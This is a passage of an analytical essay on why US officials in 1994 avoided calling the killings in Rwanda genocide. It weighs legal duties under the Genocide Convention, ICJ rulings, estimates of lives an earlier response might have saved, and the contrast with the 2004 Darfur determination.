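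Diplomats from other countries remembered the same fear. In June 2014 about forty people, including four former Security Council ambassadors, met in The Hague to review the decisions of 1994 using declassified documents. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April – July 1994* is a transcript of the second day. Karel Kovanda of the Czech Republic said that a government that identifies genocide must act or violate the Convention. Ibrahim Gambari of Nigeria said Boutros-Ghali knew that the word brought an obligation the major powers were not prepared to meet. David Hannay, Britain's ambassador at the time, recalled that foreign ministry lawyers told diplomats not to use such words without a great deal of evidence, to avoid triggering the Convention. The speakers were recalling events from twenty years earlier and knew how much criticism had followed, but they had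 represented three different governments, so the fear was probably not limited to Washington.

Shattuck came close to giving the legal explanation in his memoir. Buchwald and Keith quote him as writing that the United States had avoided "what was arguably an international legal responsibility" to do something about a genocide in progress. He was one of the officials who sent Christopher the May memorandum, so he had seen the lawyers' advice that a finding of genocide would bring no particular legal consequences.

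Officials could also fear the word without believing in any legal duty. Their internal notes from April and May show they expected it to bring political demands for action, and some diplomats did mean to use it to create those demands. Colin Keating of New Zealand, who presided over the Security Council in April, told the Hague conference that he had wanted to reach "over the top of the people with whom we negotiated" to the American public. Kovanda's draft statement of 28 April, which named the killing as genocide, was part of that effort. It gave Keating a new story for the journalists who waited outside the Council each day. But the United States may not have been the main obstacle that week. Scheffer said the cables from 28 April show no US objection to the word. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's notes, the Council's group of non-aligned countries, which included Rwanda,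 insisted on removing it.

Some officials worried less about being pushed into action than about being seen to do nothing. This worry assumed that the government would not act. They expected US credibility to suffer if they named the crime and then let it continue, which Power calls understandable. She also reports that Susan Rice, then on Clarke's staff, asked at an interagency teleconference in late April what the effect on the November congressional elections would be "if we use the word 'genocide' and are seen as doing nothing". Tony Marley, the US military liaison to the Arusha peace process, remembered that his State Department colleagues could hardly believe anyone would say this aloud. Rice told Power that she did not recall the incident, and that if she had said it, it was "completely inappropriate, as well as irrelevant".

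Buchwald and Keith's best evidence that political pressure mattered is that Christopher accepted "acts of genocide" but resisted "genocide". Weak evidence of genocide would have been a reason to avoid both terms. They conclude that fear of creating political pressure influenced the decision, as well as doubt about the facts.

### Caution in the middle of a war

Those who defend the caution, or at least ask for some understanding of it, can point out that reports of a civil war were true, as Power acknowledged at the Carnegie Council. During the first three weeks, the most influential US policymakers described the dead as casualties of that war, and they have since insisted that they saw the deaths that way.

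Many also expected the killing to be brief. Someone told Bushnell that "these people do this from time to time". Six months earlier, ethnic violence in neighbouring Burundi had killed about 50,000 people with little foreign reaction, and US officials who worked on Africa expected something similar in Rwanda. Bushnell thought her diplomats would soon be back in Kigali. At The Hague, Kovanda said genocide was so far outside a diplomat's normal experience that he and his colleagues were slow to recognise it. He said the Argentine ambassador had in good faith called the events a humanitarian catastrophe. Jean-Marc de La Sablière, who ran African affairs at the French foreign ministry, said his ministry needed several weeks to grasp the scale of the killing. He thought it probably took longer because foreign diplomats had left early.

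Power told the Carnegie Council that many people who noticed the extermination and cared about it were afraid of raising a false alarm, because they might not be invited to the next meeting if the killing proved not to be genocide. She said that even Alison Des Forges, the Human Rights Watch historian who knew Rwanda better than anyone in the US government, avoided the word while trying to keep her access to senior officials. This is hard to reconcile with Power's own article, in which she wrote that by 19 April Human Rights Watch was calling for the term to be used.

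These reasons apply mainly to April. By the middle of May, the State Department's lawyers and analysts thought the evidence was strong, and the case for caution depends more on Bosnia. If the department had used plain "genocide" for Rwanda, reporters could have asked why it would not say the same about the Bosnian Serbs, against whom the legal case was weaker. Buchwald and Keith note that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia eventually convicted people of genocide for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, but not for the atrocities of 1992 to 1994, which Congress had been asking Christopher about. If the department wanted the same wording for both countries, it had some reason to choose the more guarded one. In public, Christopher defended the phrase as the language of the treaties.

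Diplomats trying to arrange a ceasefire had a further reason to avoid the word. They had to deal with both sides, and it would be difficult to stay neutral after calling one side's conduct genocide. Power criticized this neutrality, arguing that it is useful in a negotiation but that outsiders who confront a genocide need to take the victims' side. UNAMIR's mandate also assumed that there was a peace to keep. The conference report, *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), concluded that governments had relied entirely on the Arusha agreement and had no backup plan.

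Dallaire kept pushing for a ceasefire. He told the conference that the RPF refused to stop fighting until the government stopped the slaughter, while the government said it was too busy fighting the RPF to do so. De La Sablière recalled that many people believed, perhaps mistakenly, that only a ceasefire would end the massacres and let in aid. Washington also pressured the RPF. Charles Murigande, who handled the RPF's relations with the United States, remembered State Department officials sternly warning him in early June that the RPF should not capture the town of Gitarama.

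Hannay thought the only alternative to the Arusha agreement was to let the RPF take over by force, and that "the UN does not do that sort of thing." He admitted that he had grown uneasy about calls for a ceasefire, because government forces were murdering people on their own side of the line and a ceasefire would merely have legitimised this. By the end of April, Gambari was telling the Council that a ceasefire could stop the fighting between the two armies but not the killing of civilians.

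### A decision already made

The order of events suggests another explanation. The Security Council had reduced UNAMIR, with US support, by 21 April. Power dates the government's debate about the word to the last week of April, although Scheffer remembered officials discussing it on 12 April. Whichever date is right, Power found that nobody debated sending US troops. "It was a foregone conclusion that the United States wouldn't intervene", a senior official told her. In three months neither Clinton nor Lake convened the cabinet-level officials to discuss the killings. Lake said that Rwanda had been "a no-show", not even a sideshow, and that he had been obsessed with Haiti and Bosnia.

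If this is right, officials had already ruled out intervention and chose language that fitted that policy, so plainer language would not have changed it. Ferroggiaro writes that they "knew so much, but still decided against taking action", which makes it doubtful that another description of the facts would have moved them. Hannay reached a similar conclusion at The Hague. He did not think the lawyers' caution about the word had been sensible, but he also did not think that "it made any difference to what was actually done".

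Participants give different accounts of where the decision came from. Shattuck's memoir dwells on the debate over terminology, but in 2014 he attributed the decision mainly to PDD-25, the directive on peacekeeping. He called it a "straightjacket" and said it had governed policy in practice before the White House formally adopted it in May. Scheffer, who had worked on the directive for the US mission to the UN, noted that the drafting began in February 1993, long before the battle in Mogadishu. Bushnell said that her bureau had never wanted to be in Rwanda because it was trying to reduce the number of peacekeeping operations in Africa. She said the plane crash and the Belgian withdrawal gave it "the excuse we needed to pull the plug".

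Michael Barnett, a political scientist who worked at the US mission to the UN that April, gives a more sympathetic account of the officials. When he introduced Power at the Carnegie Council, he said that he had probably spent the first days of the genocide writing talking points for withdrawing the peacekeepers. After Somalia, he and his colleagues believed that the UN could not risk another failure. He later concluded that decent, well-meaning people had thought staying out was right as well as practical. Officials who believed this would have had less need for evasive wording, since they did not think they were neglecting a duty.

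Monique Mujawamariya, the Rwandan human rights monitor who met Lake in April, told the Hague conference that she had run after Albright in a UN hallway, urging her to recognise that genocide was taking place. By her account, Albright replied that this was Mujawamariya's struggle, and that her own job was to get decisions that served her country. Albright remembered their contact very differently, writing in her memoir that she "learned much" from a meeting with Mujawamariya. A US cable records a meeting between them on 21 April. Mujawamariya also said that a sympathetic chairman in Congress told her no American interest in Rwanda could justify "coffins full of Marines".

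Buchwald and Keith open their study with Des Forges's testimony to a House subcommittee in early May, in which she described several steps that the United States and others could take to halt the slaughter. She called herself a pragmatist and said that if she had to choose between saying the word and saving lives, she was for saving lives: "Let's not deal with the word if the word is troublesome." She then reminded the members of their moral obligation and said that what was happening was genocide. Her offer to drop the word makes sense only if governments can feel that obligation without it.

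Power told the Carnegie Council that, about two weeks into the killing, Des Forges had already urged Lake to consider options besides military intervention, such as jamming the radio and reinforcing Dallaire. He took notes. When she asked what she could do to make it happen, he said, "Make more noise. The phones are not ringing." Public indifference may have determined the government's response, in which case using the word "genocide" would have changed nothing. But the phones may also have been quiet partly because the government was not calling the killing genocide. Buchwald and Keith allow for both explanations when they write that avoiding the word seemed "both to reflect and enable" the wish of many governments to escape responsibility.

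Some who play down the label think that arguing about it can slow a response. Scheffer told the conference that the word prompts legal analysis, which delays decisions. He prefers "atrocity crimes", which covers genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes, so that governments can act before a court has decided which of these occurred. Jean-Marie Vianney Ndagijimana, a former Rwandan ambassador to France, used the word "genocide" in a radio interview as early as 10 April 1994. Twenty years later he said that an obsession with it had created the idea that nobody would act until someone had legally proved genocide. According to Buchwald and Keith, Power has also cautioned against focusing on the word during a crisis.

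### Clinton's speech in Kigali

In March 1998 Clinton admitted to officials and survivors at Kigali airport that the United States and the rest of the world had not done "as much as we could have and should have done" to contain the killing. He said that people like him all over the world had been "sitting in offices, day after day after day", and "did not fully appreciate" the depth and speed of the terror.

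Power calls the speech "a carefully hedged acknowledgment". In her view, it implied that the United States had done a good deal but not quite enough, when in fact it had led the effort to remove the peacekeepers. She also objects that Clinton did not address whether he and his advisers could reasonably have been expected to understand what was happening. Someone who thinks the caution was honest can take Clinton at his word, and Power grants that many top officials did not fully appreciate what the daily reports meant. For those who think the policy came first, the more important admission is that the United States should have done more, because it concerns actions rather than vocabulary.

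### What would help to decide between them

The explanations depend partly on what each official feared in May 1994, which nobody can now establish exactly. They also depend on factual questions that other evidence can help to settle, such as whether the Genocide Convention obliged the United States to act in Rwanda. If it did, the officials who feared the word's legal consequences understood their position better than the lawyers who advised Christopher. Otherwise, their fear was a misunderstanding or an excuse.

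Power's accusation is much more serious if governments behave differently once they have called something genocide, while Des Forges's willingness to give up the word is easier to defend if they don't. Finally, officials may tend to put off using any label that brings duties with it, including in other countries and in fields unrelated to mass killing. The more general that habit is, the less Somalia, Bosnia or the particular people in office explain why the word was avoided in 1994.

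## Whether the Genocide Convention obliged the United States to act

Article I of the Genocide Convention commits the parties to prevent and punish genocide, but it does not specify where a government must act, by what means, or how hard it must try. The US government held that the article required nothing of it in Rwanda. Human rights groups argued in 1994 that a government that failed to act became an accomplice. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled in 2007 that a state must use the means it has once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk of genocide. By that standard, the case against the United States is good but not certain. Under any of these readings, Washington could not have escaped any duty by avoiding the word "genocide".

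### Three readings of Article I

The US government holds that the duty to prevent applies only on its own territory and adds nothing to the specific duties in the treaty's later articles. Buchwald and Keith show that those duties are modest. Article V requires each party to pass laws against genocide, which the United States had done. Article VI requires a state to try people accused of genocide on its territory, unless an international court does so. Article VII deals with extradition, which remains subject to each country's own laws and treaties. An announcement by the Secretary of State that genocide had occurred in Rwanda would have created no new duties for the United States under these articles. The State Department still held this view in 2004, when a memorandum on Darfur noted that the department had "rejected arguments by some human rights advocates" for a broader reading.

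The treaty's structure gives this reading some support. Most of the Convention concerns criminal law, and Article VIII only permits states to call on the United Nations. The duty to prevent genocide takes up only half a sentence, and governments that meant to bind each other to stop genocide anywhere in the world would probably have written more. But Article VI expressly refers to the territory where the crime took place, and Article I has no such limit. A duty limited to a state's own territory would also do little to protect most victims, because the government in charge of the territory is often the one killing them.

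Alan Kreczko, who rejected the human rights groups' argument, summarized it in an email of 26 May 1994, now in the Clinton Library's *Rwanda II, 1994* folder. He reported their claim that "failure to act makes one legally responsible as an accomplice". The Convention does list complicity among the acts that states must punish, but an accomplice normally helps the person who commits the crime. The groups were extending the idea to governments that had merely stood by.

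In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice said that Article I of the Genocide Convention creates a duty of its own and "is not to be read merely as an introduction" to the articles that follow. The duty also extends beyond a state's borders. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. As Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) notes, it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish that genocide, but not for committing it.

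How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. According to Buchwald and Keith, that capacity depends on such things as distance and political ties. A state that has means likely to deter those people must make "such use of these means as the circumstances permit". The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. It does not require, or even entitle, a state to intervene militarily in another country.

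The Court held that a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped, even if it can prove that its own efforts would not have been enough. It reasoned that several states acting together might have prevented what none could have prevented alone. The Court also separated this duty from complicity, which requires a positive act of help to the killers. This weakens the argument that a passive government is an accomplice, but such a government can still break the duty to prevent.

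The International Court of Justice issued this ruling in 2007, thirteen years after the killing in Rwanda. When a court interprets a treaty, it is supposed to explain what the text already meant, and the Court applied its standard to Serbia's conduct in 1995. It is therefore fair to ask how the United States would have fared under the same standard in 1994, but not to blame officials for failing to follow a ruling that did not yet exist. Their one hint of it came in April 1993, when the Court, in a case about killings across the border in Bosnia, ordered Yugoslavia to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide. Even so, no country could have forced the United States to answer for Rwanda in that court, because it had ratified the Convention on condition that any case against it would need its specific consent.

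### The means Washington had in April and May 1994

Under the US reading, the United States had no duty to prevent the killing because it took place in Rwanda. Under the Court's reading, whether the United States had to act depends on what it knew and what it could have done.

The date the duty began is debatable. On 11 April the Pentagon warned that hundreds of thousands could be killed, but its forecast did not mention any intent to destroy a group. Joyce Leader, however, had known since 7 April that killers in Kigali were looking for Tutsi, and Scheffer remembered officials discussing "acts of genocide" on 12 April. By 23 April the CIA was using the word "genocide" in its daily report. A court could reasonably choose a date around 12 April, and would struggle to justify one after 23 April. The choice matters because the United States made its most damaging decisions about UNAMIR between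 those two dates.

The United States had much less influence over the killers than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serbs. It was thousands of miles away, had closed its embassy, and had no special influence over Rwanda's interim government. France had been a patron and arms supplier of Habyarimana's government, as Ferroggiaro points out, so a duty that grows with influence would have been greater for France. But the United States had a permanent seat on the Security Council, diplomats who could telephone Rwandan commanders, and aircraft that could interfere with radio broadcasts.

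The State Department's instructions of 15 April told US diplomats that the "highest priority" was a "full, orderly withdrawal" of UNAMIR. They added that the withdrawal did not need a Security Council resolution, which Ferroggiaro thinks would have attracted international criticism. Rwanda's ambassador reported the Council's discussions back to his government. That weekend the interim government's ministers met in Kigali and decided to extend the killing to the rest of the country. Ferroggiaro writes that they knew the Council was in retreat. If this knowledge influenced their decision, the US position encouraged the killers as well as failing to deter them.

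Keeping UNAMIR in place would not have required American soldiers, so the Court's refusal to impose a duty of military intervention does not excuse the US position. The better defence is that Belgium was leaving anyway, the remaining force was weak, and the Council voted unanimously to reduce it. The law is also unsettled on whether a Council vote is one of the means a state must use to prevent genocide.

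By May, Washington could no longer plausibly claim ignorance, but much of the killing was over. Officials were arguing about a new UN force. Around 11 May, according to a Pentagon record that Ferroggiaro quotes, State Department and White House staff wanted their superiors to support a "Chapter VII operation wearing Chapter VI sheep's clothing". Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the use of force, while Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Pentagon's staff thought their colleagues were presenting a possible combat mission as ordinary peacekeeping, and strongly opposed the proposal.

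On 13 May the United States sent instructions to New York rejecting a UN plan to send a strong force straight into Kigali. It was "not prepared at this point to lift heavy equipment and troops" there. It was willing to consider protected zones along Rwanda's borders, though it recognised that troops might have to use lethal force to defend those as well. The several thousand Rwandans under UNAMIR's protection in Kigali would have to rely on the existing "ad hoc" efforts until someone arranged an alternative. The Court's standard would not have obliged the United States to fight its way into the city. Its refusal to fly in other countries' troops is harder to defend, because few governments had aircraft that could do it.

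The United States did make direct calls to Rwandan commanders. State Department officials regularly urged Rwandan leaders to stop the killing, with little effect. When Bushnell confronted Bagosora on 28 April, he called for a ceasefire, as Washington was also doing. Ferroggiaro calls this ironic, since the two had very different reasons for wanting one. He thinks the White House statement of 22 April, which named four commanders, was probably the only time that senior US officials focused on individuals involved in the genocide. A court might therefore accept that Washington had tried this method, but ask why it left most of the work to officials of Bushnell's rank and did not back their warnings with threats.

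Extremists used radio broadcasts to urge Rwandans to join in the killing and to shame those who held back. Some broadcasts named people to be killed and gave their locations. Human rights groups and members of Congress asked the administration to jam the signal. On 5 May Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's third-ranking official, told Sandy Berger at the White House that jamming would be "ineffective and expensive" and that it would be "wiser" to help the relief effort, according to Ferroggiaro.

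Expense is a weak reason under the Court's standard, given the resources of the US military. Wisner's doubts about whether jamming would work are more serious, because a state need not take a measure that has no prospect of helping. But the Court asks only whether a measure might have contributed to preventing genocide, and silencing a station that was telling killers where to find their victims might well have contributed. Relief supplies could help people who had already escaped but would not prevent any murders.

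A court applying the standard that the International Court of Justice set in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007 could have found against the United States, most easily over the instructions of 15 April and the decision not to jam the radio. But it would have had to go further than the ICJ did, because Serbia was Bosnia's neighbour and had what the ICJ called "undeniable influence" over the killers. The argument that the United States was an accomplice is weaker still, because it did not arm or finance the extremists. Its vote to withdraw peacekeepers was an act, but removing the victims' protection is not the same as helping the perpetrators.

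### Why avoiding the word could not avoid a duty

None of these readings makes the duty depend on what a government calls the killing. Under the US reading, Washington could have used the word "genocide" in April without acquiring any obligation in Rwanda. Under the human rights groups' argument, a government becomes responsible by failing to act, whether or not it uses the word. Under the Court's standard, the duty begins with knowledge of a serious risk, which, as Buchwald and Keith observe, would ordinarily come before anyone could determine that genocide had already occurred. Any duty to prevent would therefore have begun weeks before officials were debating a genocide determination.

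Using the phrase "acts of genocide" instead of "genocide" would not have helped a government worried about the law, because a lawyer who thought that admitting genocide created a duty to act should have advised against both. Approving only "acts of genocide" makes more sense as a way to avoid headlines.

A public statement could still matter as evidence. A government that has announced a genocide can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise silence. But under the Court's standard it is enough that the state should have known of the risk, and the CIA's report of 23 April and Donoghue's legal analysis of 16 May would prove knowledge just as well as a press statement. Both documents were secret at the time, so public silence might have delayed the use of such evidence against the government, but it would not have changed the government's obligations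 under the Convention.

Kovanda said at The Hague that identifying a genocide creates the duty to act. That version of the law is easy to remember, but under it officials have a reason to avoid the word "genocide" that they do not have under the actual treaty.

### What officials believed about the law

Officials may have sincerely feared that a finding of genocide would legally oblige the United States to act, even if that fear was unfounded. The Pentagon paper of 1 May recorded such a fear among State Department lawyers. Three weeks later, however, Christopher approved a memorandum, written with the help of the department's chief lawyer, which said that a finding would not have "any particular legal consequences" for the United States. The lawyers may have been worried about political expectations all along, or they may have looked more closely at the treaty in the meantime.

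Kreczko gave the White House the same advice on 26 May. In a short email to Steinberg, which the Clinton Library holds, he wrote that a finding of genocide "does not create a legal obligation to take particular action to stop it", though it would increase the political pressure to do something.

Kreczko addressed only whether a finding would require "particular action". He did not address whether the United States had a looser duty to do what it could. The May memorandum was qualified in the same way, by the words "particular legal consequences". The folder also lists a three-page memo that Steinberg sent to Susan Rice and others that day about "Rwanda TPs", presumably talking points. If Kreczko's advice was for those, the White House was asking about the law to decide what to say about Rwanda rather than what to do. The library at first withheld the email as confidential advice, and it became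 public only in 2014, when NHPR's *Clinton Aides Weighed Fallout Of Calling Rwanda Killing 'Genocide'* reported on its release.

This advice may not have reached everyone who needed it. Buchwald and Keith write that there are "some indications" that policymakers did not clearly understand that a finding of genocide would have no particular legal consequences. Steinberg was still asking about it several days after Christopher had approved the memorandum, and Christopher's own note of 11 June suggests that he may have been unsure too. Shattuck later spoke of a legal responsibility, but he may have rejected the lawyers' reading rather than misunderstood it.

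The dates suggest that legal concerns mattered less over time. In late April a cautious official could reasonably have worried about the treaty's obligations, since no court had explained Article I and the department's lawyers seemed uneasy. After 21 May the people deciding what to say had written advice that the word "genocide" carried no particular legal consequences, yet they avoided it for another three weeks. Some confusion about the law may have remained, but political pressure, which Kreczko had warned about, better explains those weeks.

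### The Court's 2026 ruling on Myanmar

The International Court of Justice returned to these questions in a case about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Eleven other states, including Britain, France and Belgium but not the United States, joined the proceedings to argue about what the Convention means. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide during military operations in northern Rakhine State in 2017, according to *ICJ*, a summary by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Trapp, 2026) describes the ruling as the first time the Court has held a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

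In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges of the International Court of Justice disagreed most about intent, splitting nine to six. The court examined hate speech, discriminatory laws, sexual violence, attacks on children, the burning of Rohingya villages and the resettlement of other communities in their place. It then considered whether anything other than genocidal intent could explain Myanmar's conduct.

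In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), international lawyer Marko Milanovic thinks the Court kept its strict test for inferring genocidal intent but clarified that perpetrators can have other aims at the same time. He partly agrees with the dissenting judges that the majority kept the test in form but relaxed it in practice, though he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany are more critical in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). They argue that the new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that blurring these distinctions will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections.

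The clarification about mixed aims is relevant to the US intelligence assessment of 29 April 1994, which described a plan to eliminate the RPF's potential allies. The extremists wanted to win a war and keep power, but those aims do not rule out an intent to destroy the Tutsi. If anything, the aims were connected, because the extremists treated every Tutsi as a potential ally of the RPF.

The Court now accepts that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide while there is still only a serious risk of genocide, as Pavlopoulos (2026) explains in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*. Milanovic finds this to be one clear departure from the Court's earlier case law on prevention. In 2007 the Court held that the duty began with a serious risk, but that a state could breach it only if genocide then took place. Longobardo, in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result*, questioned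 this position, under which judges could assess a state's efforts only after the killing.

The change makes little difference for Rwanda, because the genocide did take place. It matters more for governments facing a future crisis, which can no longer assume that they are safe from a finding of breach until someone has established genocide. The judgment does not settle the old dispute with the United States over whether a state must act to prevent genocide in distant countries, because the Court found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide on its own territory by people acting alongside its own security forces. Even under the US reading, a state has a duty to prevent genocide on its own territory.

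## Whether saying the word changes what governments do

Most of the genocide's Tutsi victims were already dead by 21 May 1994, when Christopher let his spokesmen say that "acts of genocide" had occurred. Whether an earlier, plainer statement would have saved some of them depends on how fast the killers worked and on what anyone would have done in response.

### What an earlier statement could have saved in Rwanda

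The political scientist Alan Kuperman gives the most detailed estimates in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, which argues against the common belief that a small force could have prevented most of the killing. In his reconstruction, most Tutsi fled their homes in the first days and gathered in churches, schools and stadiums, where crowds with machetes and clubs hesitated to attack them. Soldiers and police began arriving with rifles and grenades around 13 April, and most of these refuges fell within about a week. He puts the number of Tutsi killed at perhaps 250,000 by 21 April and about 350,000 by the end of the month, out of a final total of around 500,000.

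Kuperman then estimated what US troops could have done. He thinks Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide before about 20 April, because early reports described a civil war and came mostly from Kigali. A force of about 13,500 soldiers, with its helicopters and vehicles, would have weighed more than 26,000 tons. Rwanda is landlocked, and flying everything in would have taken 33 days at an optimistic 800 tons a day. The first units could have started work sooner, and Kuperman estimated that the force would have ended the large massacres in the fourth or fifth week after the order, saving about 125,000 people. Smaller operations, including one that used only aircraft, might have saved 75,000 to 100,000.

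Kuperman calculated this for an order given around 20 April. The later rows of the table apply the same delay to the dates when US officials made or announced their choices about the word.

| Date of order | Position on the word in Washington | Tutsi already dead | End of the large massacres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Officials discuss it in private | About 250,000 | 15 to 25 May |
| 28 April | Shelley declines to use it | Nearly 350,000 | 23 May to 2 June |
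| 21 May | Christopher approves "acts of genocide" | More than 350,000 | 15 to 25 June |
| 10 June | Christopher says "genocide" in Istanbul | More than 350,000 | 5 to 15 July |

The RPF took Kigali on 4 July, so troops ordered in on the day of Christopher's remark would have finished their work when the war was nearly over. By these figures, the three weeks officials took to move from "acts of genocide" to "genocide" led to far fewer deaths than their silence in late April. Even for April, 125,000 is an upper limit, because it assumes that using the word would have immediately led to a large US invasion, which nobody in Washington was proposing.

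Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, rejected almost every step of this argument. She wrote that US officials knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal programme were taking over the government, and that some of them knew of a three-month-old CIA study that had predicted half a million deaths. She also accused Kuperman of exaggerating the speed of the killing. He replied that the study was low-level work, that only one of its three scenarios was so bad, and that Des Forges herself had not raised the possibility of genocide in a newspaper article on 17 April. He had the stronger argument on speed, because he could quote her own 1999 book, in which she wrote that the killers murdered hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in the first two weeks.

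Des Forges's stronger argument was that stopping the killers did not require a division of troops. She wrote that the organisers twice called off attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at the Hôtel des Mille Collines in Kigali after outraged telephone calls from foreign governments. Human Rights Watch found that the few peacekeepers who acted on their own initiative protected thousands of people. Des Forges told the magazine Reason that Kuperman's figures were "unrelated to reality", because Rwanda was highly centralised and a fairly small force in the capital could have deterred the organisers.

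Kuperman answered that the massacres went on for three months despite repeated condemnation. He also thought that news of an approaching army might have made the killers hurry. The hotel and the peacekeepers' posts are good evidence that foreign attention protected people where foreigners were watching, but much weaker evidence about the villages, where no foreigners were. Still, if Des Forges was right about the organisers, a blunt accusation in mid-April, backed by threats, might have saved more people than Kuperman's division. His figures cannot rule this out because they only cover what troops and aircraft could do.

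### The change of policy in May

Washington changed its position on UNAMIR that spring. In mid-April it wanted all the peacekeepers out. On 29 April Boutros-Ghali, who had changed his mind, offered the Security Council three options, the first being to send 5,500 more troops. *Case of Rwanda* records that the United States opposed sending them, and that no African country had yet volunteered soldiers. By 11 May, according to Kwibuka, Clinton was offering money and logistical help for a larger force, but no US personnel. On the night of 16 May the US ambassador told the Council that her government would accept the 5,500.

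The people pressing for the word in those weeks were often also pressing for troops. They included the US Committee for Refugees and the Council members who, according to Buchwald and Keith's study for the Simon-Skjodt Center for the Prevention of Genocide, thought that mentioning genocide would strengthen their position. Boutros-Ghali spoke publicly of genocide on 4 May. All this happened shortly before Washington gave way, so it is reasonable to think it helped.

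But the documents that Ferroggiaro collected do not link the change to the word. Estimates of the dead had risen tenfold in two weeks, and other governments wanted to act. Either of these could have moved Washington without any debate over the word. The government's own choice of words cannot have caused the change, because Christopher approved "acts of genocide" several days after his ambassador had accepted the larger force, so any effect the word had in May came from other people's use of it.

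The United States also did not accept the force wholeheartedly. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the Council "buckled under U.S. pressure" and put off sending most of the troops, and that several ambassadors were angry about their first encounter with the new peacekeeping directive. According to a summary of a French newspaper report in the France Génocide Tutsi archive, about 500 Ghanaian soldiers would go to Kigali airport at once, along with 175 military observers whom the UN had evacuated in April, and the peacekeepers could not use force to end the fighting.

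On 20 June Dallaire cabled New York that UNAMIR had "patiently waited for its expansion" since the vote. Unredacted's *Rwanda Peacekeeping Force Commander Romeo Dallaire* (2015) notes that neither new troops nor supplies had reached him by then, and that the troops did not arrive until mid-August. Ferroggiaro says the full force arrived in September, a month after Dallaire finished serving in Rwanda. The US change in May, whatever its cause, came too late and too slowly to protect many people.

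### Darfur: the survey and the legal advice

The best test of the word came ten years later in Darfur, in western Sudan, because the US government publicly called the attacks there genocide, without hedging, while they were still going on. Two rebel groups had taken up arms in 2003. The Sudanese government responded with its army, air force and Arab militias known as the janjaweed, who attacked the villages of the region's non-Arab peoples. By August 2004 the attackers had completely destroyed more than 405 villages. About 1.2 million people had fled to other parts of Darfur and 200,000 to Chad.

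US officials were already trying to get other governments to react. At the UN Commission on Human Rights that April, they called the attacks "ethnic cleansing", and the US delegation was the only one to object when the commission adopted a milder text. Some of the officials thought better information would help, so in July and August a team made up mostly of independent experts interviewed 1,136 refugees in Chad.

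For the State Department's *Documenting Atrocities in Darfur*, interviewers picked a sector of a refugee camp at random and went from a fixed point to every tenth dwelling. They listed the adults in each one, chose one at random, and spoke to that person in private through a translator. Of those interviewed, 61 per cent had seen attackers kill a relative, and four fifths had seen their village completely destroyed. Two thirds reported bombing from the air. About half said soldiers and militiamen had attacked together, and a third had heard racial insults during the attack. The team also asked 400 of the refugees about rebels. Nearly nine in ten said there had been no rebel activity near their village before the attack, and 91 per cent said nobody had defended it. Those answers are hard to reconcile with an ordinary campaign against an insurgency.

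This was careful work for a war zone, but it could only sample people who had reached Chad, which left out the dead and the much larger number of people still in Darfur. Only 8 per cent of those interviewed were Fur, although the Fur are the largest non-Arab group in the region. More seriously, refugees could describe what the attackers did and shouted, but could not say whether their commanders meant to destroy a people or to drive them off their land. The investigators had deliberately asked about this. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Colin Powell's Decision to Declare Genocide in Darfur* (2011), State Department staff had hoped for "clear evidence" either way, and did not get it. William Taft, the department's legal adviser, thought the facts could justify either conclusion. Pierre Prosper, the ambassador for war crimes issues, found the case for genocide overwhelming, though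 he recalled that the best evidence of intent came from outside the survey.

Before the survey began, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage asked what a finding of genocide would commit the government to. On 25 June, Taft, Craner and colleagues (2004) advised him in *Genocide and Darfur* that it would have "no immediate legal" consequences for the United States, as distinct from moral or political ones, and that it "can act as a spur" to other governments. They also told him, wrongly, that Sudan had not joined the Genocide Convention. If true, this would have weakened any legal case against its government.

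The journalist Rebecca Hamilton has argued that this advice influenced Secretary of State Colin Powell's decision to use the word. The National Security Archive's *Characterization of Darfur violence as "genocide" had no "legal consequences" for U.S* (2011) contrasts the advice with the May 1994 paper in which officials worried about having to "do something". Christopher had received almost the same legal advice as Armitage, which weakens the contrast. The difference in 2004 was that senior officials wanted to draw attention to the crisis. Powell had lost patience with the Sudanese government, and Lorne Craner, who ran the human rights bureau, remembered him saying that there was "not going to be another Rwanda".

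### Powell's statement and what followed it

On 9 September 2004, Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that genocide had been committed in Darfur, that the Sudanese government and the janjaweed were responsible, and that it "may still be occurring". The Pulitzer Center's article calls this the first time the executive branch had applied the word to an ongoing conflict. That leaves out Christopher's remarks about Rwanda in June 1994. Christopher was giving way under questioning, however, while Powell had chosen the occasion himself.

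He then told the senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination", according to the transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Current Situation in Sudan and the Prospects for Peace* (2005). He said the United States was already doing everything it could, and that the victims needed the same help whether people called it civil war, ethnic cleansing or genocide. He did ask for a UN investigation, citing Article VIII of the Convention. He also announced $20.5 million to start enlarging an African Union mission that then had 125 monitors and 305 soldiers for an area about four fifths the size of Texas. Nothing in his testimony suggests that this money depended on the finding.

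His president, George W. Bush, described the matter differently in January 2008, saying that "once you label it 'genocide' you obviously have to do something about it". But most of what the United States did in the meantime was slow and indirect.

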